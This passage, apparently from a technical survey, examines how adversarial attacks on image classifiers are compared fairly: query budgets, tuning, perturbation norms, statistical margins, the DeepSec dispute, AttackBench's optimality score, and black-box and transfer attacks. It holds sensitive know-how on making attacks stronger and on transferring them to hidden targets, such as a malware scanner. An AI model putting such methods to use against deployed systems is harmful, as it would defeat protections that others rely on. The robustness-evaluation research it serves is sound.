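Averaging only over inputs where every attack succeeds is fair, but it discards the hard inputs, where B's advantage is largest. If the researcher adds a third attack that succeeds on only ten inputs, at most ten remain for the comparison. Counting failures as 3 keeps every input, but the result depends on an arbitrary number. Counting them as infinite avoids that choice but makes the mean unusable. The input-by-input count doesn't require assigning a size to failures, but it treats a difference of 0.001 the same as a difference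 of 1.

Published papers often average distortion over successful attacks only. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) compares three attacks on a detector of adversarial digits and gives distortions "averaged over successful examples" next to the success rates. Readers can tell from the success rates that the averages may cover different images, but not how the attacks compare on the same images.

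### Scoring an attack on something it doesn't optimize

Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD usually use their whole budget, so a minimum-norm attack will nearly always have a smaller average perturbation. To measure a fixed-budget attack's perturbation size meaningfully, a researcher has to find the smallest budget at which it succeeds on each input. Dong and colleagues did this for the fast gradient sign method, with a line search over ε followed by a binary search.

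It is a mistake to judge a minimum-norm attack by its success rate with no limit on the perturbation. That rate should always be 100%, so a lower rate can reveal a broken search, but the rate doesn't show whether the perturbations are small. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance instead. A researcher who wants a success rate can set a distance threshold and count every adversarial example beyond it as a failure, as long as the paper states the threshold.

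Brendel and colleagues chose measures that suited the attacks they compared with their own boundary-following attack. In ℓ∞, they used the success rate within a budget, because the competing attacks were two versions of PGD, which works within a fixed budget. In the other norms, they used the median distance, because most of the competing attacks look for the smallest perturbation.

An attack can also look weak because the researcher measures its perturbations in a norm other than the one it minimizes. In the linear example, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation for input B lowers both features by 0.1, and the smallest ℓ2 perturbation lowers them by 0.084 and 0.112. The ℓ2 attack looks worse when measured in ℓ∞ (0.112 against 0.1), and the ℓ∞ attack looks worse when measured in ℓ2 (0.141 against 0.14), although each found the exact minimum in its own norm. The difference is tiny with two features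 but can be large with thousands, because an ℓ∞ attack changes nearly all of them.

### Counting steps instead of queries

Two attacks that both take 100 steps may need very different amounts of computation. A fairer unit is the query, which is one forward or backward pass through the attacked network. A step of PGD takes two queries, a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient, while a step of an attack that uses no gradients may take only one. If the attacker averages the gradient over 30 random draws to deal with a randomized defense, each PGD step takes 60 queries.

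Using several target classes and random restarts further multiplies the number of queries. PGD with 100 steps uses 200 queries. With nine target classes and 20 random starting points for each, it uses 36,000, but a paper could still describe it as a 100-step attack.

Unequal numbers of restarts can make the weaker attack look better. Suppose that on a given input, a single run of attack A succeeds 30% of the time and a single run of attack B succeeds 10% of the time. If B gets ten independent runs and A gets one, B's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so B looks more than twice as good. If A also got ten runs, its chance would be 97%.

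Cinà and colleagues list internal restarts and parameter searches among the unfair advantages they found in published comparisons. Their benchmark gives every attack the same limit on forward and backward passes.

Even when every attack has the same query limit, the choice of limit can affect which one looks better. Brendel and colleagues plotted each attack's results against the number of queries. Their ℓ∞ attack generally overtook PGD after about ten queries, because it used the first few to find a starting point. Their ℓ2 attack was close to its final result after 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini and Wagner's attack often needed several hundred steps. A very low limit would therefore have favored PGD in the ℓ∞ comparison, and a very high one would have hidden most of the new attack's speed advantage.

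Giving attacks equal compute matters less when testing a defense. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a tester should use the strongest result available, however many queries it took. But someone choosing between two attacks for routine use has good reason to compare them at equal compute.

### Tuning one attack and not the other

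According to Carlini and colleagues, different settings of the same attack can change its success rate by an order of magnitude. The published distances for Carlini and Wagner's attack on Mądry's MNIST network also range from 2.11 to 4.22 depending on how the attack was run. A researcher who tunes a new attack carefully but runs the old one with its default settings is therefore partly measuring the difference in tuning.

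Brendel and colleagues measured some of these effects. For their baseline, they ran attacks with eight settings, five times each, and kept the smallest perturbation for each image. Performance fell by only 4% with one setting instead of eight, but by 15% to 19% with one setting and one run. The figures for PGD and for Carlini and Wagner's attack were similar. Running the same attack with more settings and more repetitions can thus make it look better by a margin that many papers would report as progress.

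The attacks differed much more in their sensitivity to badly chosen settings. When the learning rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack was wrong by a factor of ten, its performance fell by almost half, and larger errors made it useless. The new attack lost less than 15% when its only important setting was wrong by a factor of 100. To make the comparison fair, Brendel and colleagues tried up to 96 combinations of settings for the older attack. That is the right way to find out which attack is stronger at its best, but it hides a practical advantage of the new one, since many users will never try 96 combinations.

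The best setting can also depend on the budget, so Wu and colleagues combine each attack's best results from several settings. The queries used to test those settings should count toward the attack's query total. Researchers should also choose the settings on different inputs from those used in the final comparison, or some of the apparent improvement may be luck.

### Choosing the budget where the gap is widest

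Even when two robustness curves never cross, the choice of budget determines how much better the stronger attack looks. Suppose the perturbation sizes attack A needs follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and attack B needs a perturbation 10% smaller on every input.

| Budget | Success rate of A | Success rate of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1 point |
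| 0.95 | 31% | 71% | 40 points |
| 1.2 | 97.7% | nearly 100% | 2 points |

All three rows describe the same 10% advantage. If a paper reports only the middle row, its figure is correct, but readers will probably overestimate the improvement.

Brendel and colleagues compared their attack with PGD at budgets chosen to bring accuracy near 50%. In untargeted ℓ∞ attacks, their largest gain was 14 percentage points, on an undefended ImageNet network at a budget of 0.0006. That budget is about a seventh of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so rounding to whole steps would erase the perturbation. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the gain was 0.1 points at a budget of 0.03, which is close to the standard 8/255. The new attack may well be the better search method in both cases, but a tester who used the standard budget on the CIFAR-10 network would hardly have noticed the improvement.

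Readers often can't check for this. Wu and colleagues surveyed how papers on new attacks compare them with older ones and found that most compare single points, and that curves serve only as additional evidence.

### How much of the difference is chance?

Researchers often test attacks on a sample of 1,000 inputs. If an attack succeeds on half of them, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, roughly 3 points either way. The margin would be almost 10 points with 100 inputs and about 1 point with 10,000.

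If a researcher tests two attacks on separate samples of 1,000 inputs each, and both succeed about 50% of the time, the margin of error for the difference between their success rates is 4.4 percentage points. Testing both attacks on the same inputs usually gives a much smaller margin, because an unusually easy or hard sample affects both alike. The difference then depends only on the inputs where one attack succeeds and the other fails.

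Suppose A flips 520 of 1,000 inputs and B flips 500 of the same 1,000. The meaning of this 2-point lead depends on how often the attacks disagree:

| Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | A's lead | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 inputs | 10 inputs | 2 points | 1.2 points |
| 260 inputs | 240 inputs | 2 points | 4.4 points |

If neither attack were better, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would then happen in about 0.2% of comparisons, and one at least as uneven as 260 to 240 in about 40%. The two success rates are the same in both rows, so readers can't judge the difference unless the paper also reports how the disagreements split.

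In the AutoAttack results for the Carmon network, accuracy was 59.54% under targeted APGD and 60.12% under FAB, a difference of 58 images out of 10,000. If the two attacks had been tested on separate samples of that size, the margin of error would have been about 1.4 points, more than twice the difference. But they were tested on the same images, and accuracy under all four attacks together was 59.53%, so FAB broke at most one image that targeted APGD missed. Targeted APGD broke at least 58 that FAB missed, so its lead on this network is not due to chance.

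These margins account only for variation from the choice of inputs. An attack with random starting points can also give different results on the same inputs, and researchers have to repeat the whole run to measure this variation.

### The dispute over DeepSec

Several of these problems occurred together in DeepSec, a platform in which Ling and colleagues reimplemented many attacks and defenses to compare them. They published it at a leading security conference in 2019. Carlini (2019) called its results "fundamentally flawed and misleading" in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, which he presented as a poster at the same conference.

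One of his examples concerns two attacks that aim at the class the network considers least likely. LLC takes a single step, and ILLC takes many. ILLC is much the stronger attack, but a DeepSec table of results on defended CIFAR-10 networks seemed to show the opposite. The platform created adversarial examples on an undefended network, kept those that fooled it and tried only these on the defended ones. For a network with adversarial training, the results were:

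| | LLC | ILLC |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that fooled the undefended network, out of 1,000 | 134 | 1,000 |
| Share of those that also fooled the defended network | 38.8% | 16.3% |
| Number that fooled both networks | 52 | 163 |

LLC has the higher percentage because its denominator contains only the 134 images on which it had already worked, but ILLC fooled both networks on about three times as many images. DeepSec did not report how the defended network handled the other 866 LLC images. LLC would have needed 111 more successes among them to match ILLC's count.

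Carlini (2019) raised this point on GitHub in *Comparing attack effectiveness is done incorrectly*. The reply said that the table measures how well defenses cope with examples that had already succeeded, not attack success rates. Another table compares the attacks on one network and the same images, and LLC is not the stronger attack there. Carlini agreed with this reading but expected people to cite the table as evidence that LLC is stronger against defended networks.

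The reply is right that the table supports comparing defenses within the LLC column, since every defense there faces the same 134 examples. The mistake is to compare results between the LLC and ILLC columns. However, DeepSec also averaged each defense's results over all the attacks, which gives a weak attack as much influence as a strong one. Carlini objected that security depends on the strongest attack, and that these averages also mix norms. An average score of 60% would describe a defense's performance against an attacker who picks ℓ∞ 50% of the time, ℓ2 45% of the time and ℓ0 5% of the time, and then picks an attack at random.

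DeepSec's code was also a problem. DeepSec reported a 30.4% success rate for the fast gradient sign method on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, while Carlini's implementation reached 66% on the same network. When he ran DeepSec's implementation 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Drawing 1,000 new images for each run would by itself produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. With a standard deviation of 6.8 points, single runs of two equally good attacks could easily differ by 10 points, and DeepSec published no error bars. An early draft of Carlini's critique also objects that DeepSec gave success rates for attacks that have no perturbation limit.

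The two sides also disagreed about budgets. DeepSec used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, about three and six times the usual 8/255, and went up to 0.6 in one test. In the GitHub thread *Epsilon values studied are too large to be meaningful* (Carlini, 2019), the owner of DeepSec's code repository answered that the literature had no uniform standard and that Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The owner added that the larger values served only for a simple test of whether bigger perturbations are easier to detect. Carlini replied that a study with a single budget should choose a representative one, and that it is unfair to test a network at 32/255 if its developers trained it for 8/255. The owner's point about the missing standard is partly valid, since the usual budgets are mostly conventions, but it does not justify 0.6, which allows an attacker to turn any image gray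 and change it further.

The deepest disagreement was about whether to attack the undefended network at all. In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (Carlini, 2019), the repository's owner replied that the DeepSec paper openly assumes an attacker who doesn't know about the defense, and that nobody can prove an attack tailored to a defense is the best one possible. That is true, but even an imperfect tailored attack lowers the upper estimate of robust accuracy, while examples made for another network may leave it far too high. Carlini asked that the paper state, wherever it drew general conclusions, that it had tested only transferred examples. He wrote that a speaker at another security conference had already quoted DeepSec as evidence that existing defenses work against white-box attacks.

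## Can a single score rank attacks fairly?

A fair ranking of attacks requires the same inputs and query limit for every attack, and a measure that doesn't depend on one perturbation budget. AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, meets all three conditions. Its optimality score is a single number that compares each attack's perturbations with the smallest ones that any of the tested attacks found. Large gaps in this score have exposed serious problems in popular attack libraries, but gaps of a point or two between leading attacks mean little.

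### How the benchmark runs an attack

The benchmark puts a wrapper around the classifier and leaves each attack's code unchanged. The wrapper counts the forward and backward passes for each image. After 2,000 queries, it returns the correct label and a gradient of zero for anything the attack submits, so the attack can finish without crashing but can't make any more progress.

The wrapper also records the smallest successful perturbation among all the points the attack tried. This corrects for PGD implementations that return only their last point. Without the wrapper, someone using the same library may get worse results than the published ones.

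A limit of 2,000 queries allows 1,000 steps of PGD, which Cinà and colleagues consider enough for attacks to converge.

A fixed-budget attack doesn't search for the smallest perturbation, so the benchmark runs it at ten budgets for each image. In ℓ∞, the first budget is 1/255. The benchmark doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one budget that fails and one that succeeds. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint between them.

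Suppose an attack can flip an image's label at any budget of 5.3/255 or more. It fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255. The next six budgets are 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125 (all divided by 255), and the last is the smallest budget tested that works. The ten runs share the 2,000 queries, so each gets about 200, or 100 steps of PGD.

### From distances to a score

For each image, the best-known distance is the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack in the benchmark. Together, these distances give a robustness curve that is at least as low as any single attack's curve. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this best-known curve reaches zero, which is the largest of the best-known distances. An attack's score on one network is then

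score = (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the best-known curve)

Both areas are measured over budgets from 0 to ε₀. If an attack never succeeds within ε₀, the area under its curve is clean accuracy times ε₀, and it scores 0. An attack that finds the best-known distance for every input scores 1.

Attacks A and B from the earlier four-input example have these distances:

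| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Area from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Attack B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Best-known | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.25 |

The largest best-known distance is 4, so ε₀ is 4. Clean accuracy is 1, so the box has an area of 4. Both attacks score (4 − 2.5) / (4 − 2.25) = 1.5 / 1.75, or about 0.86.

The score can also be calculated input by input. Each correctly classified input contributes ε₀ minus its distance, or 0 if the distance is larger than ε₀. A's contributions are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and B's are 2, 2, 2 and 0, so both total 6. The best-known distances total 7, so both attacks again score 6/7, or 0.86. On the last input, A's perturbation of 4 and B's of 6 both contribute 0 because neither is below ε₀.

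Dividing by the second difference corrects for clean accuracy. The earlier attack needed a perturbation of 0.2 on every correctly classified input. If the best-known distances average 0.15 and ε₀ is 0.4, its score is (0.36 − 0.18) / (0.36 − 0.135) = 0.8 with a clean accuracy of 90%, and (0.24 − 0.12) / (0.24 − 0.09) = 0.8 with 60%.

Finally, the benchmark averages each attack's scores over several networks and ranks the attacks by this average, separately for each norm.

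### Which attacks lead?

AttackBench covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' inventors. Cinà and colleagues ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 networks and 35 of them on four ImageNet networks. They report 815 runs, although these counts imply only 650. The networks include two without defenses, several with adversarial training, one trained for certification and one with the k-winners-take-all defense.

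The table gives the average scores of the two best attacks in each norm, multiplied by 100.

| Norm | CIFAR-10, first | CIFAR-10, second | ImageNet, first | ImageNet, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | FMN, 85.3 | σ-zero, 99.8 | FMN, 87.5 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | APGD, 90.9 | APGD, 98.0 | PDPGD, 97.3 |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9 | APGD, 92.9 | DDN, 98.6 | Targeted APGD, 98.1 |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6 | APGD, 97.5 | Targeted APGD, 99.2 | PDPGD and FMN, 98.2 |

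PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) is a minimum-norm attack from 2021. Some of the benchmark's creators also helped invent σ-zero, DDN or FMN. This possible conflict of interest is a modest concern, because their code is public and other researchers' attacks lead in ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

Neither fixed-budget nor minimum-norm attacks are better in every norm. Fixed-budget attacks took the first four places in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, even though the benchmark ranks attacks by how small their perturbations are, while minimum-norm attacks took the first three in ℓ0. A good fixed-budget attack combined with a search over budgets can therefore be as good at finding small perturbations as an attack designed to do so.

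Cinà and colleagues note that most of the leading attacks rescale the gradient, so its raw size does not determine the step length, and shorten their steps as the search goes on. This is a correlation, since they did not remove each feature in turn to measure its effect. The basic iterative method and PGD both use a fixed step size, yet they came third and fourth in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

The limit on queries doesn't equalize running time. Among ℓ1 attacks on ImageNet, APGD scored 98.0 and PDPGD 97.3, but APGD took about three times as long. VFGA, an ℓ0 attack that stops early, averaged only 388 forward and 18 backward passes on CIFAR-10 and still came third with a score of 80.2. But on ImageNet it succeeded on just 63.6% of images.

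An average over networks can also hide an attack's strengths. ALMA, a minimum-norm attack that adjusts its penalty during the search, beat the overall leader, DDN, on one of the two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, where it had the highest ℓ2 score (98.4). It also tied for the highest score on the undefended network (98.9), but it scored only 62.5 on the other adversarially trained network and 37.6 on the k-winners-take-all network, so its average was not in the top five.

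The inventors' version of FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, did even worse on the k-winners-take-all network. It scored 1.4 in ℓ2. Its success rate was 93.6% with no limit on the perturbation, but its perturbations were far larger than necessary.

### The same attack in different libraries

On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm, the original implementation of APGD scored 90.9, while the version in the ART library scored about 26. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to one default setting, the number of random starting points per run, which is five in ART and one in the original. The extra starts used up the queries before the search reached small perturbation budgets. ART's version still succeeded on 98.8% of images with an unlimited perturbation budget, so its success rate barely revealed the problem.

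More starting points normally make an attack stronger, so the setting isn't a mistake in itself. It does badly only when 2,000 queries have to be split across a search over ten budgets. A user who runs ART's version at a single budget with plenty of queries may not have this problem.

On ImageNet, the original APGD scored only 36.2 in ℓ2 and 39.1 in ℓ∞, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 95.9 and 97.0. The original used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib's version used the DLR loss, which may explain the gap. In a 2025 summary of the benchmark, Cinà and colleagues advise users to check an attack's code before relying on its results.

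Other implementations hardly searched at all. With no limit on the perturbation, a working attack should reach a 100% success rate, but Foolbox's version of the boundary-following attack by Brendel and colleagues averaged 38.3% on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm. Even that figure overstates the attack's performance, because the benchmark counts an image as a success if the network already misclassified it. On four of the five networks, these images account for nearly all of the successes. The attack averaged at most two backward passes on those networks, so it almost never got past its starting procedure. The same weakness produced the infinite median on the Carmon network.

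The TorchAttacks version of APGD stopped after one forward pass when it received images in batches, so it apparently changed none of them. It should score 0 by the formula, but its published ℓ2 scores on the five networks range from 56 to 71. When Cinà and colleagues ran ℓ∞ attacks on one image at a time, the TorchAttacks version did about as well as the original, which scored 98.5.

The scores of implementations that fail on many images are therefore unreliable. The leaders' scores are more reliable because they succeeded on nearly every image, but some of them are very close. APGD ranked below its targeted version in the main ranking but above it in the test with single images.

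### Combining attacks under a query limit

None of the attacks scored 100 in any norm, so a combination can improve on the best single attack. A and B score 0.86 each, but taking the smaller of their two perturbations for each input gives a score of 1. Combining A with an attack that finds the same distances would leave the score at 0.86. An attack's own score therefore doesn't show how useful it is in a combination.

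In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published combinations of minimum-norm attacks for total limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They built them step by step:

1. Start with no attacks.
2. For each attack in the pool, calculate how much the combination's average score would rise if the attack got more queries, and divide the gain by the number of extra queries.
3. Make the change with the largest gain per query.
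4. Repeat until the queries run out or no change improves the score.

For example, suppose that 200 more queries for one attack would raise the score by 0.02, and 100 more for another would raise it by 0.015. The second attack gets its queries first because it raises the score more per query. This procedure may not find the best allocation, but trying every one would take far too long.

The pool contains seven attacks. Each run can use up to 1,000 queries, and most attacks can also run from extra random starting points. All seven can target each of the nine most likely wrong classes. APGDmin, one of the seven, is a new version of APGD that adjusts its perturbation budget during a single run, so it doesn't need a separate run at each of ten budgets.

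In ℓ2, the combination for 4,000 queries gives 1,000 to ALMA, 1,600 in total to two versions of APGDmin, and 1,400 to PDGD. DDN, which led the benchmark in ℓ2, gets no queries at any of the three limits. This doesn't contradict DDN's ranking, because the two studies used different networks. DDN may get none because it finds few small perturbations that the other attacks miss.

Scionis and colleagues chose the combinations using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others. The average scores of the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points, so the choice carries over well to new networks, at least similar ones.

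The table compares the 12,000-query combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 test networks. The last column shows how much lower the average accuracy at the standard budget was under each combination than under AutoAttack.

| Norm | Score at least as high as AutoAttack's | At least as strong at the standard budget | Average advantage at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
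| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The combinations do best in ℓ2, where 4,000 queries were enough to match or beat AutoAttack at the standard budget on all 13 networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack averaged 6,983 queries and left accuracy at 70.9%, while the 4,000-query combination left it at 70.2%. The largest gain was on an ImageNet network, where AutoAttack left accuracy at 20.3% and the 12,000-query combination left it at 15.5%.

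In ℓ∞, AutoAttack is still better at the standard budget. The 12,000-query combination beat it on only one of the 13 networks and tied on four. Most of the differences are small, but on one ImageNet network AutoAttack left 32.2% with 3,244 queries, and the combination left 33.1% with 12,000. Scionis and colleagues point out that they chose the combinations for the whole curve, which puts the combinations at a disadvantage at any single budget.

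AutoAttack doesn't produce a distance for each image, so to score it, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls steeply and then levels off, these lines lie above it, which makes AutoAttack look slightly weaker than it is. In ℓ∞, six of the combination's ten wins on score were by less than half a point, so some of them may be due to the straight lines.

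### What happens when the pool changes?

The score measures how close an attack comes to the smallest perturbations in the pool, and even those may be larger than necessary. The average excess was only 2% to 4% on Marro and Lombardi's small networks, but nobody knows what it is on the much larger networks in the benchmark.

A new attack can change the scores of all the others. If it finds smaller perturbations on one network and ε₀ stays the same, every older attack's score on that network falls by the same factor. Their order on that network doesn't change, but their order by average score over several networks can. Suppose one attack scores 0.90 and 0.70 on two networks, and another scores 0.70 and 0.88. The first has the higher average, 0.80 to 0.79. If a new attack reduces both scores on the first network by a fifth, to 0.72 and 0.56, the second has the higher average, 0.72 to 0.71.

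Cinà and colleagues respond that their pool is much larger than those in earlier comparisons, and that the leaderboard can recalculate all scores from stored results when someone submits a new attack. Scionis and colleagues describe the score as relative to its pool. Both answers are reasonable, but a published score needs a date or a fixed version of the pool. The pool is also less varied than its 102 implementations suggest, because many of them are versions of the same attack.

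### One input can set the range

The hardest input has an outsized influence on the scores because its best-known distance sets ε₀. Suppose we add a third attack, C, with distances of 3, 3, 3 and 2. It improves the best-known distance only for the last input, from 4 to 2. This lowers ε₀ to 2, and over the shorter range A's score rises from 0.86 to 1 while B's falls from 0.86 to 0. C also scores 0, even though it found the smallest perturbation for the hardest input.

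An unusually robust input can also push every score toward 1. Without C, suppose both A and B need a perturbation of 20 for a fifth input, so ε₀ is 20. The contributions then add up to 70 for A, 68 for B and 71 for the best-known distances. Both scores rise from 0.86, A's to 0.99 and B's to 0.96, although neither attack has improved on the first four inputs. With thousands of inputs, a single one rarely has such a large effect, but a few outliers can still make weak attacks look close to the best.

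Cinà and colleagues chose this scaling deliberately, arguing that attacking a more robust network is harder, so the same gap between two curves should lower an attack's score less. This adjustment makes sense if the whole network is more robust, but ε₀ depends on a single input. Ending the range at the budget where the best-known curve falls to 1%, for example, would keep the adjustment and make it less sensitive to outliers.

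### Which budgets, settings and attacks count?

The score gives equal weight to every budget between 0 and ε₀. Reducing a perturbation from 4/255 to 3/255 counts as much as reducing one from 30/255 to 29/255, if both are in that range. Someone testing a claim about 8/255 may care about neither. This is why the ℓ∞ combinations could score higher than AutoAttack on ten networks while beating it at the standard budget on only one. Equal weights avoid having to choose a budget, and Cinà and colleagues also publish the curves for readers who need a particular one.

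The ranking also depends on the settings. Cinà and colleagues ran nearly every attack with its default settings, which shows what users get if they change nothing and prevents the researchers from tuning their favorites. But the defaults suit some attacks better than others. Most versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack are set to take 10,000 steps for each of several values of c, but the benchmark allowed only 2,000 queries for the whole search. The ranking therefore doesn't show how well this attack would do with the tens of thousands of queries it normally uses.

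Finally, both pools contain only attacks that use gradients. This matters most for networks that mask their gradients, because all the attacks in the pool may miss the same adversarial examples. AdvLib's APGD scored 95.8 in ℓ∞ on the benchmark's k-winners-take-all network. But in the AutoAttack comparison, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did much better than APGD on a network with the same defense. A score near 100 on such a network may only mean that the attack is as good as other attacks that rely on gradients.

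Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reliably evaluate defenses that hide their gradients. Both groups say that attacks that don't use gradients could be added to the pool, since the score requires only a distance for each input.

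## How is success measured without access to the model's gradients?

The attacks that AttackBench ranks all use gradients from the model they attack, which an outsider usually can't compute. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks that do without this access. The attacks differ in what the attacker can learn from the target model:

- In a score-based attack, the attacker submits inputs and sees the scores for all classes or for the top few. Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, works this way.
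- In a label-only attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label. A face-recognition service that answers "match" or "no match" gives away no more than this.
- In a transfer attack, the attacker can't try anything out on the target. They build the adversarial example on a substitute model of their own and hope that it fools the target too. Someone trying to get malware past a victim's scanner may have no other option.

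An attack's success rate depends heavily on how much of the model's output is available to the attacker. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeded on 20% of inputs within 10,000 queries, while attacks with access to every score succeeded on nearly all of them.

### Success rate, size and queries

A query attack has three results: how often it succeeds, how large its perturbations are and how many queries it needs. More queries usually allow smaller perturbations, and a larger budget usually means fewer queries. A fair comparison therefore fixes two of the three:

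- At a fixed budget and query limit, compare success rates.
- At a fixed query limit and success rate, compare perturbation sizes. The median distance does this for a success rate of 50%.
- At a fixed budget and success rate, compare the number of queries.

Measuring perturbation size rather than success within a fixed budget can favor one type of attack over another. Some query attacks estimate the gradient by submitting slightly different inputs and comparing the model's answers. Suya and colleagues report that these attacks do better at finding small perturbations, while attacks that don't estimate gradients tend to do better at a fixed budget, especially under the ℓ∞ norm.

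### What the average number of queries hides

Researchers often report the average number of queries over successful attacks only. That average depends heavily on when they give up. Suppose an attack needs 100, 200, 400, 3,000 and 20,000 queries to succeed on five inputs within a fixed perturbation budget:

| Query limit | Success rate | Mean over successes | Mean with failures counted at the limit | Median |
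|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 233 | 340 | 400 |
| 5,000 | 80% | 925 | 1,740 | 400 |
| 50,000 | 100% | 4,740 | 4,740 | 400 |

The attack is the same in every row, but the mean number of queries per successful attack is about 20 times as high in the last row as in the first. A low query limit therefore makes the attack look very efficient. Counting each failed attack as if it had succeeded at the limit helps a little, but still understates the number of queries needed. The median over all attacks doesn't change as long as at least half of them succeed within the limit.

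Even with a 100% success rate, an average can be hard to interpret. Suya and colleagues compared three attacks in a setting where the attacker also has four substitute models:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF uses the substitutes to choose promising directions for its queries. Hybrid-Square, which is simpler, tries adversarial examples made on the substitutes, then runs Square Attack on the inputs where they failed. An average of 117 queries would result if 95% of the inputs took a single query and the other 5% took 2,317 each. The low average may therefore be due more to how well the substitutes match the target than to the search.

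The hybrid attack also runs much of its computation on the attacker's own computer, which the number of queries to the target doesn't reflect. Suya and colleagues recommend reporting local running time as well.

### Label-only attacks start with a success

Small changes to the original input don't change its label, so an attacker who sees only labels learns nothing from them. Most label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the target model already puts in another class, and then reduce its distance from the original. The boundary-following attack of Brendel and colleagues also starts this way, but it can use gradients.

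In the earlier linear classifier example, input B is at (0.6, 0.6) and its smallest adversarial ℓ2 perturbation is 0.14. Suppose the attacker starts at (0.8, 0). One query shows that the classifier labels this point "negative", so it is an adversarial example at a distance of 0.63 from B. A binary search along the line to B takes about ten more queries and reaches the decision boundary at a distance of 0.25. Small changes do affect the label at the boundary, so the attacker can test points on both sides, work out which way the boundary runs and move along it to reduce the distance toward 0.14.

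This attack has a success rate of 100% from the first query if there is no budget, but at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 it still hasn't succeeded after the binary search. Its success rate is useful only with a stated budget and query limit. A plot of median distance against queries shows its progress better.

### Why the smallest perturbation transfers badly

A minimum-norm attack stops just past the substitute's decision boundary, but the target's boundary is usually somewhere else. Suppose the linear classifier above is the substitute and the target computes the score 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 3.3. Both label B "positive". The smallest perturbation that fools the substitute, of size 0.14, lowers the target's score from 0.9 to about 0.23, so the target's label doesn't change. The attack fails on the target only because it stops too early. Moving further in the same direction would fool the target at a size of 0.19,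 close to the target's own minimum of 0.18.

*HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025) tested six minimum-norm attacks on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, including FMN, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack. All six fooled the undefended source model on every image, but the same examples had success rates between 0% and 5.6% on four defended models.

HORNET, the paper's own method, runs a fixed-budget attack such as PGD on the source model and tests each result on the target with one query. It uses doubling and binary search to look for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds, much as AttackBench does. With PGD and at most 20 queries per image, HORNET succeeded on 93.5% to 100% of images on the same four targets. These rates aren't directly comparable with the minimum-norm attacks' 0% to 5.6%, because HORNET can enlarge its perturbations and gets feedback from the target. A fairer test would also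 let the minimum-norm attacks use 20 queries to enlarge their perturbations.

HORNET's success rates also need to be reported with a perturbation budget, since its search can go far beyond 8/255. The HORNET paper therefore reports AttackBench's optimality score, computed against a pool of attacks from the same source model only. Against one target, HORNET with PGD had a success rate of 98.9% but a score of only 0.69. Even the best attacks in that pool may be much weaker than a white-box attack.

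### When should a transfer attack stop?

Success on the substitute is a poor signal for when to stop an attack. In tests by Suya and colleagues, attacks fooled the substitutes on nearly every image almost immediately, while success on the target was still low. One targeted attack's success rate on the target rose from under 20% to almost 80% when it ran longer. Against an adversarially trained target, however, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the loss on the substitute kept rising.

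Attacks that use momentum can also get worse with more steps. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that three such attacks peaked within ten steps, and recommends plotting transfer success against the number of steps. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) proposes stopping the attack on each image at the step that worked best on all the other images. This makes comparisons fairer, but it uses the target model's outputs on those other images, which a real transfer attacker wouldn't have.

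### Equal ℓ∞ budgets, unequal perturbations

Most transfer studies give every attack the same ℓ∞ budget, often 16/255, but the perturbations can still differ widely in ℓ2 size. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, measured the difference on ImageNet. They used the root mean square change per color value, which is the ℓ2 length divided by the square root of the number of values. On a scale from 0 to 255, with a limit of 16, they report:

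| Attack | Root mean square change | ℓ2 length for a 224 × 224 image scaled to [0,1] |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | about 7 | about 11 |
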